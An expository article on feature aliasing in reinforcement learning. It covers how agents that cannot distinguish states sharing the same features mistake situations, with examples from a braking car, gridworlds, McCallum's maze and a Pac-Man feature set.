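# Feature aliasing and proxy behaviour in learned agents

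## Why merged situations get the same response

Feature aliasing occurs when a learned agent receives the same description of two different situations. The agent chooses its actions from features, a short list of numbers that summarises its surroundings, so it cannot distinguish situations that produce the same numbers. This is often harmless, but it becomes dangerous when the two situations call for different actions, because the agent can then handle the danger only by using other information that its features happen to contain.

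The subject belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. For example, the agent might control a car and repeatedly decide whether to brake.

### The parts of a learned agent

The *state* is the car's full situation, including its speed, the road's grip, and the position of every person nearby, even someone behind a parked van. The *observation* is what the sensors record of that state, such as a camera image and a speedometer reading. The *reward* is the score the designers assign to each outcome. Here, a crash scores −100, an unnecessary stop −1, and everything else 0.

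A camera image has too many possible values for an agent to learn a separate response to each one. The usual solution, described in the textbook section *Reinforcement Learning with Features*, is to reason in terms of features instead of states. A *feature map* turns the observation into the numbers the agent uses to choose its actions. Engineers write some feature maps by hand and train others. A learned feature map is called an *encoder*, and its output is called a *latent*. The car in this example has a very poor feature map with two outputs, its own speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

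The *policy* is the rule that gives, for each feature value, the probability of each action. The *value function* is the agent's estimate of the future reward to be had from a state, or from taking an action in a state. Kang, in the lecture *On-policy Prediction with Approximation*, describes the two usual ways to store it: as a weighted sum of the features, or as a neural network. In both, the learned numbers are the *weights*. For the car, a weighted sum would be

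value of driving on = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance to the vehicle ahead

and training consists of nudging w₁ and w₂ until the estimates fit the rewards. No setting of w₁ and w₂ makes this estimate respond to a pedestrian, since neither feature changes when a person steps into the lane.

### The identical-response argument

Take two states. In one the lane is clear, and in the other a person is standing in it. The speed is the same in both, and so is the distance to the next vehicle. The car's features are therefore equal, and the two states are *aliased*. The set of all states that share one feature value is a *fibre*. Write φ(s) for the features of state s, and π(a | φ(s)) for the probability that the policy takes action a there. Then, for any two states s and s′ on one fibre:

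1. φ(s) = φ(s′), by the definition of a fibre.
2. So π(a | φ(s)) = π(a | φ(s′)) for every action a.

This proof does not depend on the reward, the size of the network or the length of training, so changing any of these cannot avoid the result unless the features themselves change. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove the same result for a safety filter, a program that accepts or refuses each action a robot proposes. They call a fibre *contaminated* for an action if that action is safe in one of its states and unsafe in another. Because the filter gives the same verdict for every state in a fibre, it is wrong about at least one state in a contaminated fibre.

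Most fibres are harmless, because a feature map is meant to merge situations that call for the same response, such as a red parked van and a blue one. *Bad Habits* (2023), a study of how agents come to hold too little information, repeats an older observation by the computer scientist McCallum that useful abstraction and harmful aliasing both come from merging situations. Whether merging helps or harms depends on whether the discarded difference matters to the choice of action.

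Merged situations get the same action probabilities, but if those probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, the policy can still act differently on two occasions. If the car brakes with probability 0.3 at some feature value, it may stop for the pedestrian on Monday and roll through an empty lane on Tuesday. These two runs aren't evidence that it can tell the cases apart. Testing that would require repeating both cases many times and comparing how often the car brakes in each.

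Memory also complicates the argument. A car that keeps recent camera frames may have recorded the pedestrian walking behind the van, so its stored frames would differ between "person behind van" and "nobody behind van" even if the current images are the same. The argument still holds if the agent's memory is counted among its features. Two situations are then aliased only if they match in both current input and memory.

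A safe run and an unsafe run can produce the same latents indefinitely. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system whose state is a pair of numbers, of which the encoder passes on only the first. The first number stays at zero. The second either stays at zero or starts slightly above it and grows exponentially, making the system less safe as it grows. Both runs yield the same latents and control inputs at every moment, so a monitor that stores all of these from the beginning still cannot distinguish the safe run from the one that becomes unsafe without limit. If the hidden number influences the visible one, an observer can infer the hidden number from how the visible one changes, although a weak influence magnifies any measurement error.

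Learned encoders have outputs that vary continuously, so they rarely give two states exactly the same features, but nearly equal features have much the same effect in practice. If the policy's probabilities change by at most L for each unit of difference in the features, then states whose features are ε apart get probabilities that differ by at most Lε, which is too small to measure when ε is small enough. Whether the features are equal or only nearly equal still matters for repair, because further training can sometimes make a policy sensitive to a tiny difference, but not if the features are identical.

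### Lost in the sensors or lost in the encoder

Information can be lost at two points between the state and the decision. Let g be the map from state to observation, which the sensors determine, and E the encoder, so that φ(s) = E(g(s)). The camera image is the same whether the pedestrian is behind the van or nobody is, so g(s) = g(s′). Then E(g(s)) = E(g(s′)) for every encoder E, because a function returns only one result for each input. This is *observation loss*. To overcome it, the car needs another sensor, a memory of earlier frames, or an action that changes the view, such as creeping forward until the camera can see past the van.

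If the pedestrian is in plain view, the images differ, g(s) ≠ g(s′), but the two-number feature map discards the difference. This is *encoder loss*, and a second encoder that reads the same image can recover what the first one dropped. A sharper camera would not help, because the encoder would still discard the pedestrian. Mootz and colleagues found encoder loss in a simulated maze robot, whose latent did not retain an obstacle visible in its camera images.

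A learned encoder keeps what its training objective rewards, so it can discard even something as important as an obstacle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that predict the consequences of their own actions, that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the agent needs in order to choose between safe actions. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) hypothesises a more specific mechanism. Some training methods adjust the network only through the probabilities it gives to actions. When two states have the same best action, their target probabilities are nearly the same, so training does little to make the network represent them differently. On that account, a driving agent that should go straight on in two places gets little training to tell them apart, and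 will miss the distinction if the right action later changes in one of them.

### How wrong a shared estimate must be

Merged states share a value estimate as well as a response. Let the right values for two merged states be V and V′, a distance D apart, and let e be the single estimate the agent uses for both. By the triangle inequality,

D = |V − V′| ≤ |V − e| + |e − V′|.

The errors in the two states add up to at least D, so the estimate is wrong by at least D/2 in one of them. For the car, driving on is worth 0 when the lane is clear and −100 when somebody is in it, so any single estimate is off by at least 50 in one of the two cases. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* for predictions of what an action will do, in a theory of networks that reuse the same module in several places. The same proof works for values because it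 uses only a distance.

The bound applies to the worst-case error, which training usually doesn't minimise. An estimate of −50 would achieve the bound exactly, but a learner that minimises mean squared error settles on the average of the right answers. Suppose that 0.5% of the states in the merged group have a pedestrian in them. The average is then −0.5, which is wrong by only 0.5 in the clear lane but by 99.5 in front of the pedestrian. Wang, Gong and colleagues also show that the smallest achievable mean squared error equals the variance of the right answers within the merged group. With two answers a distance D apart and a share p of dangerous cases, that is p(1 − p)D², or 49.75 here, compared with 2,500 for the estimate of −50. As the dangerous state becomes rarer, the shared estimate moves closer to the value of the harmless one.

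A shared estimate can cause harm even where the agent's response in the merged situations does not matter. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) uses the example of an agent in front of two doors, one to a room with a treasure and the other to a room with a tiger. Once inside, the agent stays locked in whatever it does, so no action there is wrong. But it observes only "Dark" in either room, so an agent that rates each door by its estimate for the room behind it would rate both doors alike.

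### The braking example

How should the car act, given that it cannot tell the two states apart? Let p be the share of dangerous encounters among all those with the same features. Driving on costs 100 in each dangerous one and nothing otherwise, so 100p on average. Braking costs 1 in each harmless one and nothing otherwise, so 1 − p on average. Braking is cheaper when

100p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/101, or about 0.99%.

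This is the standard rule of minimum expected loss. The lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning* add that the rule can favour acting on the less probable possibility. At a share of 2%, the car should brake every time, even though the lane is clear in 98 of 100 encounters. Choosing at random whether to brake does no better, because its expected loss lies between those of always braking and never braking.

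| Share of dangerous encounters | Average cost of never braking | Average cost of always braking | Cheaper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (training) | 0.50 | 0.995 | never brake |
| 1/101 | 0.99 | 0.99 | equal |
| 5% (in use) | 5.00 | 0.95 | always brake |

When pedestrians are present in 0.5% of the merged encounters in training, the car learns never to brake. This is correct by the measure it was given, because hitting every pedestrian in these encounters produces a lower average loss than braking each time. If pedestrians are present in 5% of the encounters in use, the same policy loses 5 per encounter, while always braking would lose 0.95. A car that could distinguish encounters with a pedestrian from those without would lose nothing in either case.

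The designers could train on a different mix. For two-class problems, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to change the proportion of examples so that a standard learner makes the right decisions given the costs of errors. A car trained at 5% would brake at every one of these encounters, 95 times in 100 unnecessarily. Retraining changes the car's response to all of them, but only a change in the features can let it respond differently to the two situations.

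### Proxies

A feature map can help a car avoid hitting pedestrians even if no feature records whether a pedestrian is present. Suppose the car has a third feature, which records whether there is a marked crossing ahead. As before, 50 of the 10,000 training encounters are dangerous. Crossings account for 400 encounters, including 45 of the dangerous ones. At crossings, 11.25% of encounters are dangerous, far above the braking threshold of 1/101. Elsewhere, about 0.05% are, far below it. The best policy therefore brakes at crossings and drives on everywhere else. It makes 355 needless stops and has 5 crashes, for an average loss of about 0.09, compared with 0.50 without the crossing feature.

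The crossing has become a *proxy*, an encoded quantity that the agent uses in place of an unencoded one because the two occurred together in training. To an observer, the car seems to be watching for people. In a town where 5% of encounters are dangerous and pedestrians cross wherever they like, the same policy has an expected loss of about 4.84 per encounter, hardly better than never braking.

A proxy can also lead an agent to ignore information that its observation contains. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a thought experiment in which a network learns to drive by copying a human driver. The camera sees the street and also the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. As *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains,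 a hazard on the road causes the driver to brake, and the braking turns on the light. If a stop lasts fifty frames, the rule "brake when the light is on" fails only on the frame where the stop begins, so the training error stays low. But when the network drives, the light comes on only if the car brakes, and the car brakes only if the light is on, so a car that sets off with the light off never stops. A pedestrian in the road is visible in the image throughout, but the policy responds the same way to every scene with the light off, so all these scenes lie on one fibre.

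It therefore helps to distinguish which situations an agent's features merge, what stands in for the missing distinction, and what evidence would reveal the gap. The two-feature car merges the clear lane with the occupied one and has no proxy for the pedestrian. With the crossing feature, part of the merger remains, and a proxy covers some of it. An inspector who looks only for a proxy would miss the problem in the two-feature car, and one who looks only at that car's average cost of 0.50 would have little idea that it hits everybody.

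If an agent uses a weighted sum of named features, a researcher can detect a merger by checking the weights and seeing, for example, that none belongs to pedestrians. A neural network's features have no names, so a researcher may instead train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tests whether the network's activations contain a given piece of information. Prediction errors can also reveal a merger. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) compares the value an agent predicted for an action with the reward it then got plus the estimated value of what came next. In a world without chance events or aliasing, the two are equal when the values are correct. If the gaps within one group of merged images vary by more than a set threshold, the method treats the group as containing situations that should be distinguished. However, chance events also make the gaps vary, and a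 training set without pedestrians produces no gap that would reveal that the agent ignores them.

Low prediction error is weak evidence that an agent will behave well. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier experiment with imitation-trained drivers in a realistic video game. Drivers that also received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better on held-out data, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But they had almost twice as many collisions when driving, 6.49 against 3.38. Observing behaviour is a more direct test, provided that the tester changes one thing at a time. For example, the tester can keep the street, speed and dashboard the same, and run the scene with and without the pedestrian often enough to compare how frequently the car brakes.

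## Gridworlds in which different cells look the same

Robots run into feature aliasing easily, because two corridors or two junctions in one building can produce the same sensor readings. Crook and Hayes (2003), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, trace the usual name for this, *perceptual aliasing*, to a 1991 paper by Whitehead and Ballard. That paper simulated a robot arm that had to uncover and grasp a green block in randomly sorted piles. The program attended to two blocks at a time and received only the characteristics of those two, so different piles could look identical to it. After training, it did only slightly better than an arm choosing its moves at random.

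A gridworld is a simulated floor divided into square cells. It is usually small enough for a researcher to list every state and work out the best route from each one, which makes the problem easier to examine.

### Three cells with one view

Crook and Hayes use a gridworld that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. It has nine columns and six rows, several walls, and a goal in the top right corner. The agent moves one cell north, south, east or west, and each move gives a reward of -1 unless it ends at the goal. The agent sees only the eight squares around it, so it has observation loss: it can detect nearby walls but not its position on the grid.

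Three cells share the view that Crook and Hayes number 148. The agent should go north from the cell four squares below the goal, but south from the cell beside the wall to the left of the goal. From the third cell, on the left side of the grid, north and south are equally good. The agent has to respond the same way in all three, so its best choice is north, which is wrong only in the cell beside the wall.

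In this gridworld, the shortest routes from all the starting cells add up to 404 steps. Littman showed in 1994 that the best *memoryless* policy, which chooses each action from the current view alone, takes 416, only 12 more.

Whitehead's 1992 doctoral thesis distinguishes two kinds of harm from aliasing. The wrong turn beside the wall is *local impairment*, a bad choice in a state that the agent confuses with another. *Global impairment* affects cells that the agent can identify, and comes from the way many learners calculate values.

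### How the error spreads

Whitehead illustrated global impairment with a corridor of eight cells. The goal is at the right-hand end and gives a reward of 5,000. The other cells, numbered 0 to 6 from the left, give no reward, so the agent should always go right. The agent multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, here 0.9, for each step of delay. The correct values are therefore 5,000 for cell 6, 4,500 for cell 5, and so on down to 3,280.5 for cell 2. But cells 2 and 5 look the same to the agent, which stores one value for both.

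Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, define the value of an observation X as an average over the states that produce it:

V(X) = Σ P(s | X) V(s)

Here P(s | X) is the long-run share of visits to X on which the true state is s. Suppose the agent starts equally often in each of the seven cells and always goes right. It then passes through cell 5 twice as often as cell 2, so the average is (3,280.5 + 2 × 4,500) / 3 = 4,093.5, which is too high for cell 2 and too low for cell 5.

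Many learners do not compute this average directly. *Q-learning*, a standard method, stores a value for each action at each observation. After every move it shifts that value towards the reward just received plus γ times the best value stored for the next observation. The next observation's value may already be a blend of several states, and then the error passes from cell to cell. Let M be the best value stored for the shared view of cells 2 and 5, and consider an agent in cell 3, which looks unique:

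1. Going left leads to cell 2, so the learner values it at 0.9M.
2. Going right leads to cell 4. The next step from there leads to cell 5, so the learner values cell 4 at 0.9M.
3. Going right from cell 3 is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9M = 0.81M.

Going left from cell 3 looks better for every positive M, so changing the weights in the average would not help. With separate values for cells 2 and 5, the agent would have compared 2,952 for left with 3,645 for right and gone right. Instead it turns back at cell 3, goes right again from cell 2, and can shuttle between them for a long time. While it does, it encounters the shared view only in cell 2, which pulls M down until the preference at cell 3 may reverse. The values therefore need not converge.

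Crook and Hayes found that one-step Q-learning, which updates from the next observation only, can sometimes learn the best policy for this corridor, although Whitehead had concluded that it could not. They ran the learner 100 times for a million steps each, reducing the share of random exploratory moves from 20% to zero over the first 200,000 steps. Just over 65% of the runs reached the right policy and kept it. When they held exploration at 1% instead, the number of runs with the right policy kept rising and falling. A likely reason is that an agent that has stopped exploring no longer tries going left from cell 3, so it never raises that action's value to 0.9M, which would destabilise its policy.

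In Sutton's gridworld, Crook and Hayes compared Q-learning and a close relative, SARSA, with versions of both that use *eligibility traces*. A trace passes each reward back along a whole stretch of recent moves, so news of the goal can reach a distant cell without going through a shared value. When the agent knew its coordinates, all four methods found the 404-step solution in around 50,000 steps. With the eight-square view, 100 runs of each method ended as follows:

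| Method | Best memoryless policy (416 steps) | Slower, but reaches the goal from every cell | Fails from at least one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 0 | 64 | 36 |
| Q-learning | 0 | 81 | 19 |
| SARSA with traces | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Watkins's Q-learning with traces | 48 | 22 | 30 |

Only methods with traces reached 416 steps, but traces did not reliably prevent failure. Plain Q-learning failed least often, and its slower successful policies averaged 487 steps. A policy counts as failing if it gets stuck from even one starting cell, so a tester who started the agent in only a few cells could miss many of the failures.

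Singh and colleagues give a small example of why longer stretches help. Two observations lead, without reward, to the same merged observation. After starting from the first, the agent reliably receives a reward of 2 a step later, and after starting from the second, it does not. A one-step learner gives both the same value, the same mistake as with the doors to the treasure and the tiger. A learner that averages over several steps gives the first a higher value. In tasks that end at a goal, averaging the rewards of complete runs recovers the correct values for the policy the agent is following.

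### When the look-alike needs the opposite action

A little aliasing can do a lot of harm, even though the loss in the gridworld was only 12 steps. Singh and colleagues show this with an environment of only two states, which look the same, and two actions, A and B. Taking A in the first state or B in the second gives a reward of +R and moves the agent to the other state. In either state, the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

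An agent that can see the state earns +R at every step. An agent that always chooses A earns +R at most once, then stays in the second state and loses R at every step. The table compares four policies that start in the first state. Its last column gives the discounted sum of all future rewards for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Long-run average reward per step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and chooses correctly | +R | 10 |
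| Alternates between A and B, beginning with B | +R | 8 |
| Flips a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Always chooses A | −R | −8 |

An agent that always chooses A gets a return 2γR/(1 − γ) lower than one that sees the full state and acts optimally. This gap grows without limit as R grows, so confusing just two states can reduce the return by any amount. Choosing between the two actions by coin flip recovers half of the lost average reward, and no memoryless policy does better in the long run.

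A value learner does badly here because its averages depend on its own behaviour. If it explores by flipping a coin, it spends half its time in each state, so A gives a reward of +R as often as −R, and the learner correctly values both actions at zero. If it then settles on A, it soon reaches the state where A is wrong and stays there, so zero is no longer the correct value for A. In a fully observed problem, Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent explores, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do this once observations merge states, because exploration then affects how much each state counts in the average.

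Aliasing also makes it unclear which policy is best. In a fully observed problem, at least one policy is best from every starting state. Singh and colleagues construct cases with merged states in which any policy change that improves results from one state worsens them from another. Sutton's gridworld has the same conflict, because going north at view 148 helps an agent below the goal and delays one beside the wall. The total of 416 steps is the best memoryless result only when every starting cell counts equally. A designer who cared mainly about the cells near the wall might prefer a different policy. Singh and colleagues recommend judging policies by average reward per step, which at least gives a single number to maximise.

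### When merged states share the best action

Merging two states can be unsafe even when the same action is best in both. McCallum showed this with a three-state maze, which *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* reproduces. The agent starts at a junction, x₃, facing south. Going right leads to x₁ and going left leads to x₂, both dead ends where it faces north. From either dead end, both actions lead back to the junction.

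| State | Reward for going right | Reward for going left |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (first dead end) | 0.7 | −1 |
| x₂ (second dead end) | 1 | −1.3 |
| x₃ (junction) | −0.5, leads to x₁ | −0.7, leads to x₂ |

Going right is best in both dead ends. The trip through x₂ then earns −0.7 + 1 = 0.3, and the trip through x₁ earns −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, so the agent should go left at the junction. If the agent can observe only whether it faces north or south, it can still follow the best policy, which is "left when facing south, right when facing north". But a one-step value learner stores a single value N for facing north. Leaving discounting aside, it values going right at the junction at −0.5 + N and going left at −0.7 + N. It therefore values going right 0.2 higher whatever N is, so it cannot find the best policy.

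*A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* tested whether networks create this merger themselves when the state is fully visible. It trained two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, which carry information from one step to the next. Each network received an exact code for its current state but had only two internal numbers to represent what it had seen. With REINFORCE, a method that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that follows, the LSTM failed to learn the best policy in 14 of 50 runs and the GRU in 10. Every failed run ended in the policy McCallum had predicted for merged dead ends. Networks without recurrence learned the best policy in every run.

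Two further tests support the idea that sharing a best action contributes to failure. When the experimenters reversed the rewards at x₁ so that left became best there, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed in 4 runs. In a harder version, the agent had to output two tokens for each move. It failed in 46 of 50 runs when the dead ends had the same best outputs, in 15 when they shared only the first token, and in 5 when they had different best outputs.

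The study also measured the distance between the network's internal states after the two trips. The distance quickly fell to zero in a run that failed. In a successful run, it grew as the agent learned to go left at the junction, then later shrank again without hurting performance. A near-zero distance is therefore a useful but imperfect warning sign, since it appeared in both good and bad final networks.

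Whether the merger causes the failure is less certain. McCallum's calculation concerns learners that estimate the junction's value from a stored value for the next view. REINFORCE, as usually defined, credits the choice at the junction with all the reward that follows, so 0.3 still exceeds 0.2 even if the dead ends look alike. The network may instead go right at the junction because it learned to go right at the dead ends. Reversing the rewards at x₁ would weaken that tendency too, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

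Training with DQN, which teaches a network to predict action values, reduced the failures. The LSTM failed in 5 runs and the GRU in 2 according to the study's table of results, though its text gives lower rates. The study attributes these failures to too little exploration. Because the two dead ends give different rewards, a network that represents them identically cannot predict both correctly. Value learning thus discourages a network from merging the dead ends, but it cannot find the best policy if the sensors have already merged them.

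### Which states an agent can safely merge

Li, Walsh and Littman published a general classification of state mergers in 2006. They summarise it in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* as five rules for grouping states. The rules differ in what the states in a group must have in common, and each rule in the table allows more merging than the one above it. "Planning" here means computing a policy from a known model of the grouped problem.

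| What the states in a group must share | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and the chances of moving to each other group | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the stored values may never settle |
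| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

A red van and a blue van meet the first condition if colour affects neither the rewards nor what happens next. McCallum's two dead ends and cells 2 and 5 of Whitehead's corridor meet only the last condition. The cells with view 148 do not meet even that one, because the agent must go south from one of them and north from another. The classification therefore separates the gridworld, where the agent's features rule out the best policy, from the maze and the corridor, where they allow it but a value learner may not find it.

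Walsh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a gridworld whose state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent needs both coordinates and the colour to preserve the values of all actions, but only the coordinates to preserve the best action and its value. X is enough to preserve the best action without its value, but planning with X alone produces a worse policy. They also warn that features chosen on a few practice tasks may not be enough for a new task, particularly an unusual one. Merging states can therefore be harmless throughout training but harmful later.

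States in realistic environments rarely agree exactly, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, group states that are merely similar and bound the resulting loss. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, shows that the first condition in the table is stricter than necessary. Solving a suitable grouped problem can still solve the original even if the chances of moving between groups depend on earlier history, as long as the solution depends, at least approximately, only on the group.

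*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also weakens the conditions. It requires the grouped process to track fixed weighted averages of the original states under every policy. Each group's value is then the same weighted average of the original values, so a policy that is best in the full problem corresponds to a best one in the grouped problem. The paper also bounds the error when the condition fails. However, the policy recovered for the original problem can still depend on the full state. The method saves computation for a planner that can see everything, but it does not let an agent with eight-square vision distinguish the three cells numbered 148.

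### Two ways to learn from the same groups

Even when the groups are fixed and imperfect, the choice of learning method can make a large difference. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) compares two families of methods. Approximate policy iteration estimates the value of each action under the current policy, then switches every group to the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, gradually change the action probabilities in the direction that increases the total reward.

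Let ε be the largest difference between the values of one action in two states of the same group, under any policy that treats grouped states alike. Russo measures the loss per step relative to the best policy with full sight. His bounds are:

- for policy gradient, a loss of at most 2ε wherever the method comes to rest (the abstract gives ε, but the theorem proves 2ε);
- for approximate policy iteration, a loss of at least γε / (4(1 − γ)) in a problem he constructs.

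At γ = 0.99 the second figure is 24.75ε, about twelve times the first. The gap grows as γ approaches 1, but the bounds separate the methods only when γ exceeds 8/9. The guarantee for policy gradient also requires the agent to have some chance of starting in every group.

Russo's problem is a row of cells in which each cell has a look-alike. Moving along the row carries no penalty and staying put does, so the agent should always move. The penalty for staying is ε smaller in the look-alikes, so averaging each cell with its look-alike makes staying seem ε/2 better than it is in the ordinary cells, which is just enough to change the agent's decision. In a simulation with 200 states, approximate policy iteration found the best policy on its second iteration, then left it and ended up alternating between two poor ones. Policy gradient reached the best policy and stayed there.

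Both methods can represent the same policies, so the difference comes from how they search. Policy gradient in effect weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, and it changes the policy a little at a time, so the weights stay roughly correct. Russo constructs a second problem in which policy iteration uses the right weights but still makes large changes, and it again cycles between poor policies. Large changes are also a hazard in the two-state environment of Singh and colleagues, where switching from coin flips to always choosing A immediately invalidates the average that justified the switch.

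The bound rules nothing out when merged states need opposite actions. In that two-state environment, with a coin-flipping policy, A is worth R in one state and −R in the other, so ε is at least 2R and the bound allows a loss of 4R per step. But no policy can lose more than 2R per step, because rewards range only from −R to R.

### What memory and active sensing can fix

*Learning Policies with External Memory* sorts the responses to aliasing into three classes: searching for the best memoryless policy, adding a limited memory, and building a model of the environment. Littman proved that the first is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, pursue randomised policies partly because methods with memory are computationally demanding. Randomising can avoid the worst outcome,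 but the coin-flipper in the two-state environment still averages 0 instead of +R.

A very small memory is enough there. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B, losing at most one step if it starts with the wrong one. In McCallum's maze, an agent that remembers whether it turned left or right knows which dead end it is in. For larger problems, Singh and colleagues report that the methods they reviewed for estimating the state from past readings usually assume that the number of states is known, need a lot of data, and waste the learner's early effort until the estimate becomes accurate.

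Memory cannot help an agent that has no useful history. If an agent in Sutton's gridworld restarts in a cell with view 148, it has to guess its first move because other cells have the same view. Memory also cannot distinguish states with identical histories or recover information that the encoder discarded.

The other remedy is *active sensing*, in which the agent acts to get a better view. Crook and Hayes proposed testing whether this could replace memory, eventually with a robot that pans, tilts and zooms its camera. Active sensing works only if some available view shows a difference between the cells that look the same. It can also introduce aliasing. The program controlling Whitehead and Ballard's arm can look at only two blocks at once, so it merges every scene in which those two look the same.

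An agent also has to learn that looking is worth the penalty, which is difficult when dangers are rare. Suppose the car in the braking example meets a pedestrian in 0.5% of the merged encounters, and that creeping forward carries a penalty of 0.6 but always reveals whether someone is there. Never braking carries an average penalty of 0.5 per encounter, so a car trained on these rewards learns not to look. If the share of encounters with a pedestrian later rises to 5%, the average penalty for driving on rises to 5, while the penalty for looking would still be only 0.6.

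## A Pac-Man player with a few hand-written features

A learner can store a separate value for every action in every cell of a gridworld, but Pac-Man has too many states for that. In this arcade game the player steers a figure through a maze and eats pellets while ghosts chase it, so the state is the whole board, including the position of each ghost and each remaining pellet. UC Berkeley's *Project 3*, a programming exercise for students, first has them try a Q-learner that treats every board as unique. On a tiny grid it needs 1,000 to 1,400 games before it starts to win more than it loses. On a slightly larger one it plays badly even after long training, because nothing it learns about a ghost in one position carries over to any other position.

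The exercise then replaces the full board with a few hand-written features. The player now wins almost every game after only 50 training games, even on much larger boards. It learns faster because the features merge boards that require the same response, but they also merge some that require different responses. Since each feature has a name and a single weight, a reader can work out exactly how much the weights reveal about these mistaken merges.

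### A value for each move

The method is *approximate Q-learning*. It estimates the value of making move a on board s as a weighted sum of features:

Q(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₙfₙ(s, a)

The features f describe the result of a move, and the player picks the move with the highest total. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces such learned estimates back to Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Samuel had taken up Shannon's suggestion that a value can be useful for choosing moves even if it isn't exact.

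After each move, the program makes the same comparison as ordinary Q-learning, but adjusts every weight instead of one stored value:

difference = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × difference × fᵢ(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next board, the maximum is over the moves a′ available there, and α is a small number that sets the size of each adjustment.

Course notes titled *Approximate Q-Learning* work through one update with two features, one for being near a pellet and one for being near a ghost. Their weights start at 4.0 and −1.0. For a move north the features are 0.5 and 1.0, so the estimate is 4.0 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 1.0 = 1. Pac-Man moves north, a ghost eats him, and the reward is −500. No further reward can follow, so the difference is −500 − 1 = −501. With α = 0.01, the new weights are:

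pellet: 4.0 + 0.01 × (−501) × 0.5 ≈ 1.5

ghost: −1.0 + 0.01 × (−501) × 1.0 ≈ −6.0

The estimate for the same move falls from 1 to about −5.3, which is still far from −500 because each update corrects only a small part of the error. Weld's lecture slides *Approximate Q-Learning* (2016) use the same feature values with α = 0.004, and the same loss would then give weights of about 3.0 and −3.0.

Weld sums up the rule as "blame the features that were on". The pellet feature's weight fell by 2.5 even though the pellet had nothing to do with Pac-Man's death. Later games can correct this, because Pac-Man will often be near a pellet with no ghost around. But the rule can never assign the loss to a feature missing from the list, however many games Pac-Man plays.

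Each update also changes the estimates for moves the player did not make, because all moves share the same weights. In a grid example from *Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, 2019), a bad result from moving down cut the estimate for moving right from 12.69 to −0.79.

### What the features leave out

DeNero and Klein, in *featureExtractors.py*, supply the features for the Berkeley exercise. For each possible move, their code finds the square Pac-Man would enter and calculates four numbers:

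- a constant, which is the same for every move;
- the number of ghosts one step away from that square;
- whether Pac-Man would eat a pellet there, which counts only if no ghost is one step away;
- the distance from that square to the nearest pellet, divided by the number of squares on the board.

No feature records whether a corridor is a dead end, whether a ghost two or three steps away is closing in, or whether ghosts are approaching from both sides. The code uses the positions of the walls only to find the nearest pellet and the squares a ghost can reach. This is encoder loss, because the program has the full board and discards most of it.

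The features also omit whether a ghost is dangerous. According to Swarthmore College's instructions for the game, eating a special capsule makes the ghosts safe, but DeNero and Klein's code checks only where the ghosts are. If a ghost stands between Pac-Man and the last pellet, he should turn back if he hasn't eaten a capsule and carry on if he has, but the features are the same in both cases.

Teachers of the method know that such features would help. *Going Deeper into Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists "whether PacMan is trapped" among ideal features, and Weld lists whether Pac-Man is in a tunnel, but the Berkeley code has neither feature.

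A constructed example shows what this omission can do. Pac-Man stands at a T-junction, and a ghost three squares to the south is coming towards him. There is a pellet two squares to the west and another three squares to the east, and all other pellets are far away. On one board, the western corridor ends in a wall just past its pellet, while the eastern corridor leads to the rest of the maze. On the other board, the eastern corridor is the dead end and the western one is open. The boards are otherwise identical, and both give these features:

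| Move | Ghosts one step away | Eats a pellet now | Steps from there to the nearest pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0 | No | 1 |
| East | 0 | No | 2 |
| South | 0 | No | 3 |
| Stay | 0 | No | 2 |

Whatever the weights are, each move gets the same estimate on both boards. A player that has learned to prefer nearby pellets therefore goes west on both. This is a good move when the western corridor is open, because Pac-Man gets the pellet and can keep running. When the corridor is a dead end, he needs four moves to fetch the pellet and return to the junction, but the ghost reaches it in three. If the ghost keeps following, it catches him, so he should have gone east.

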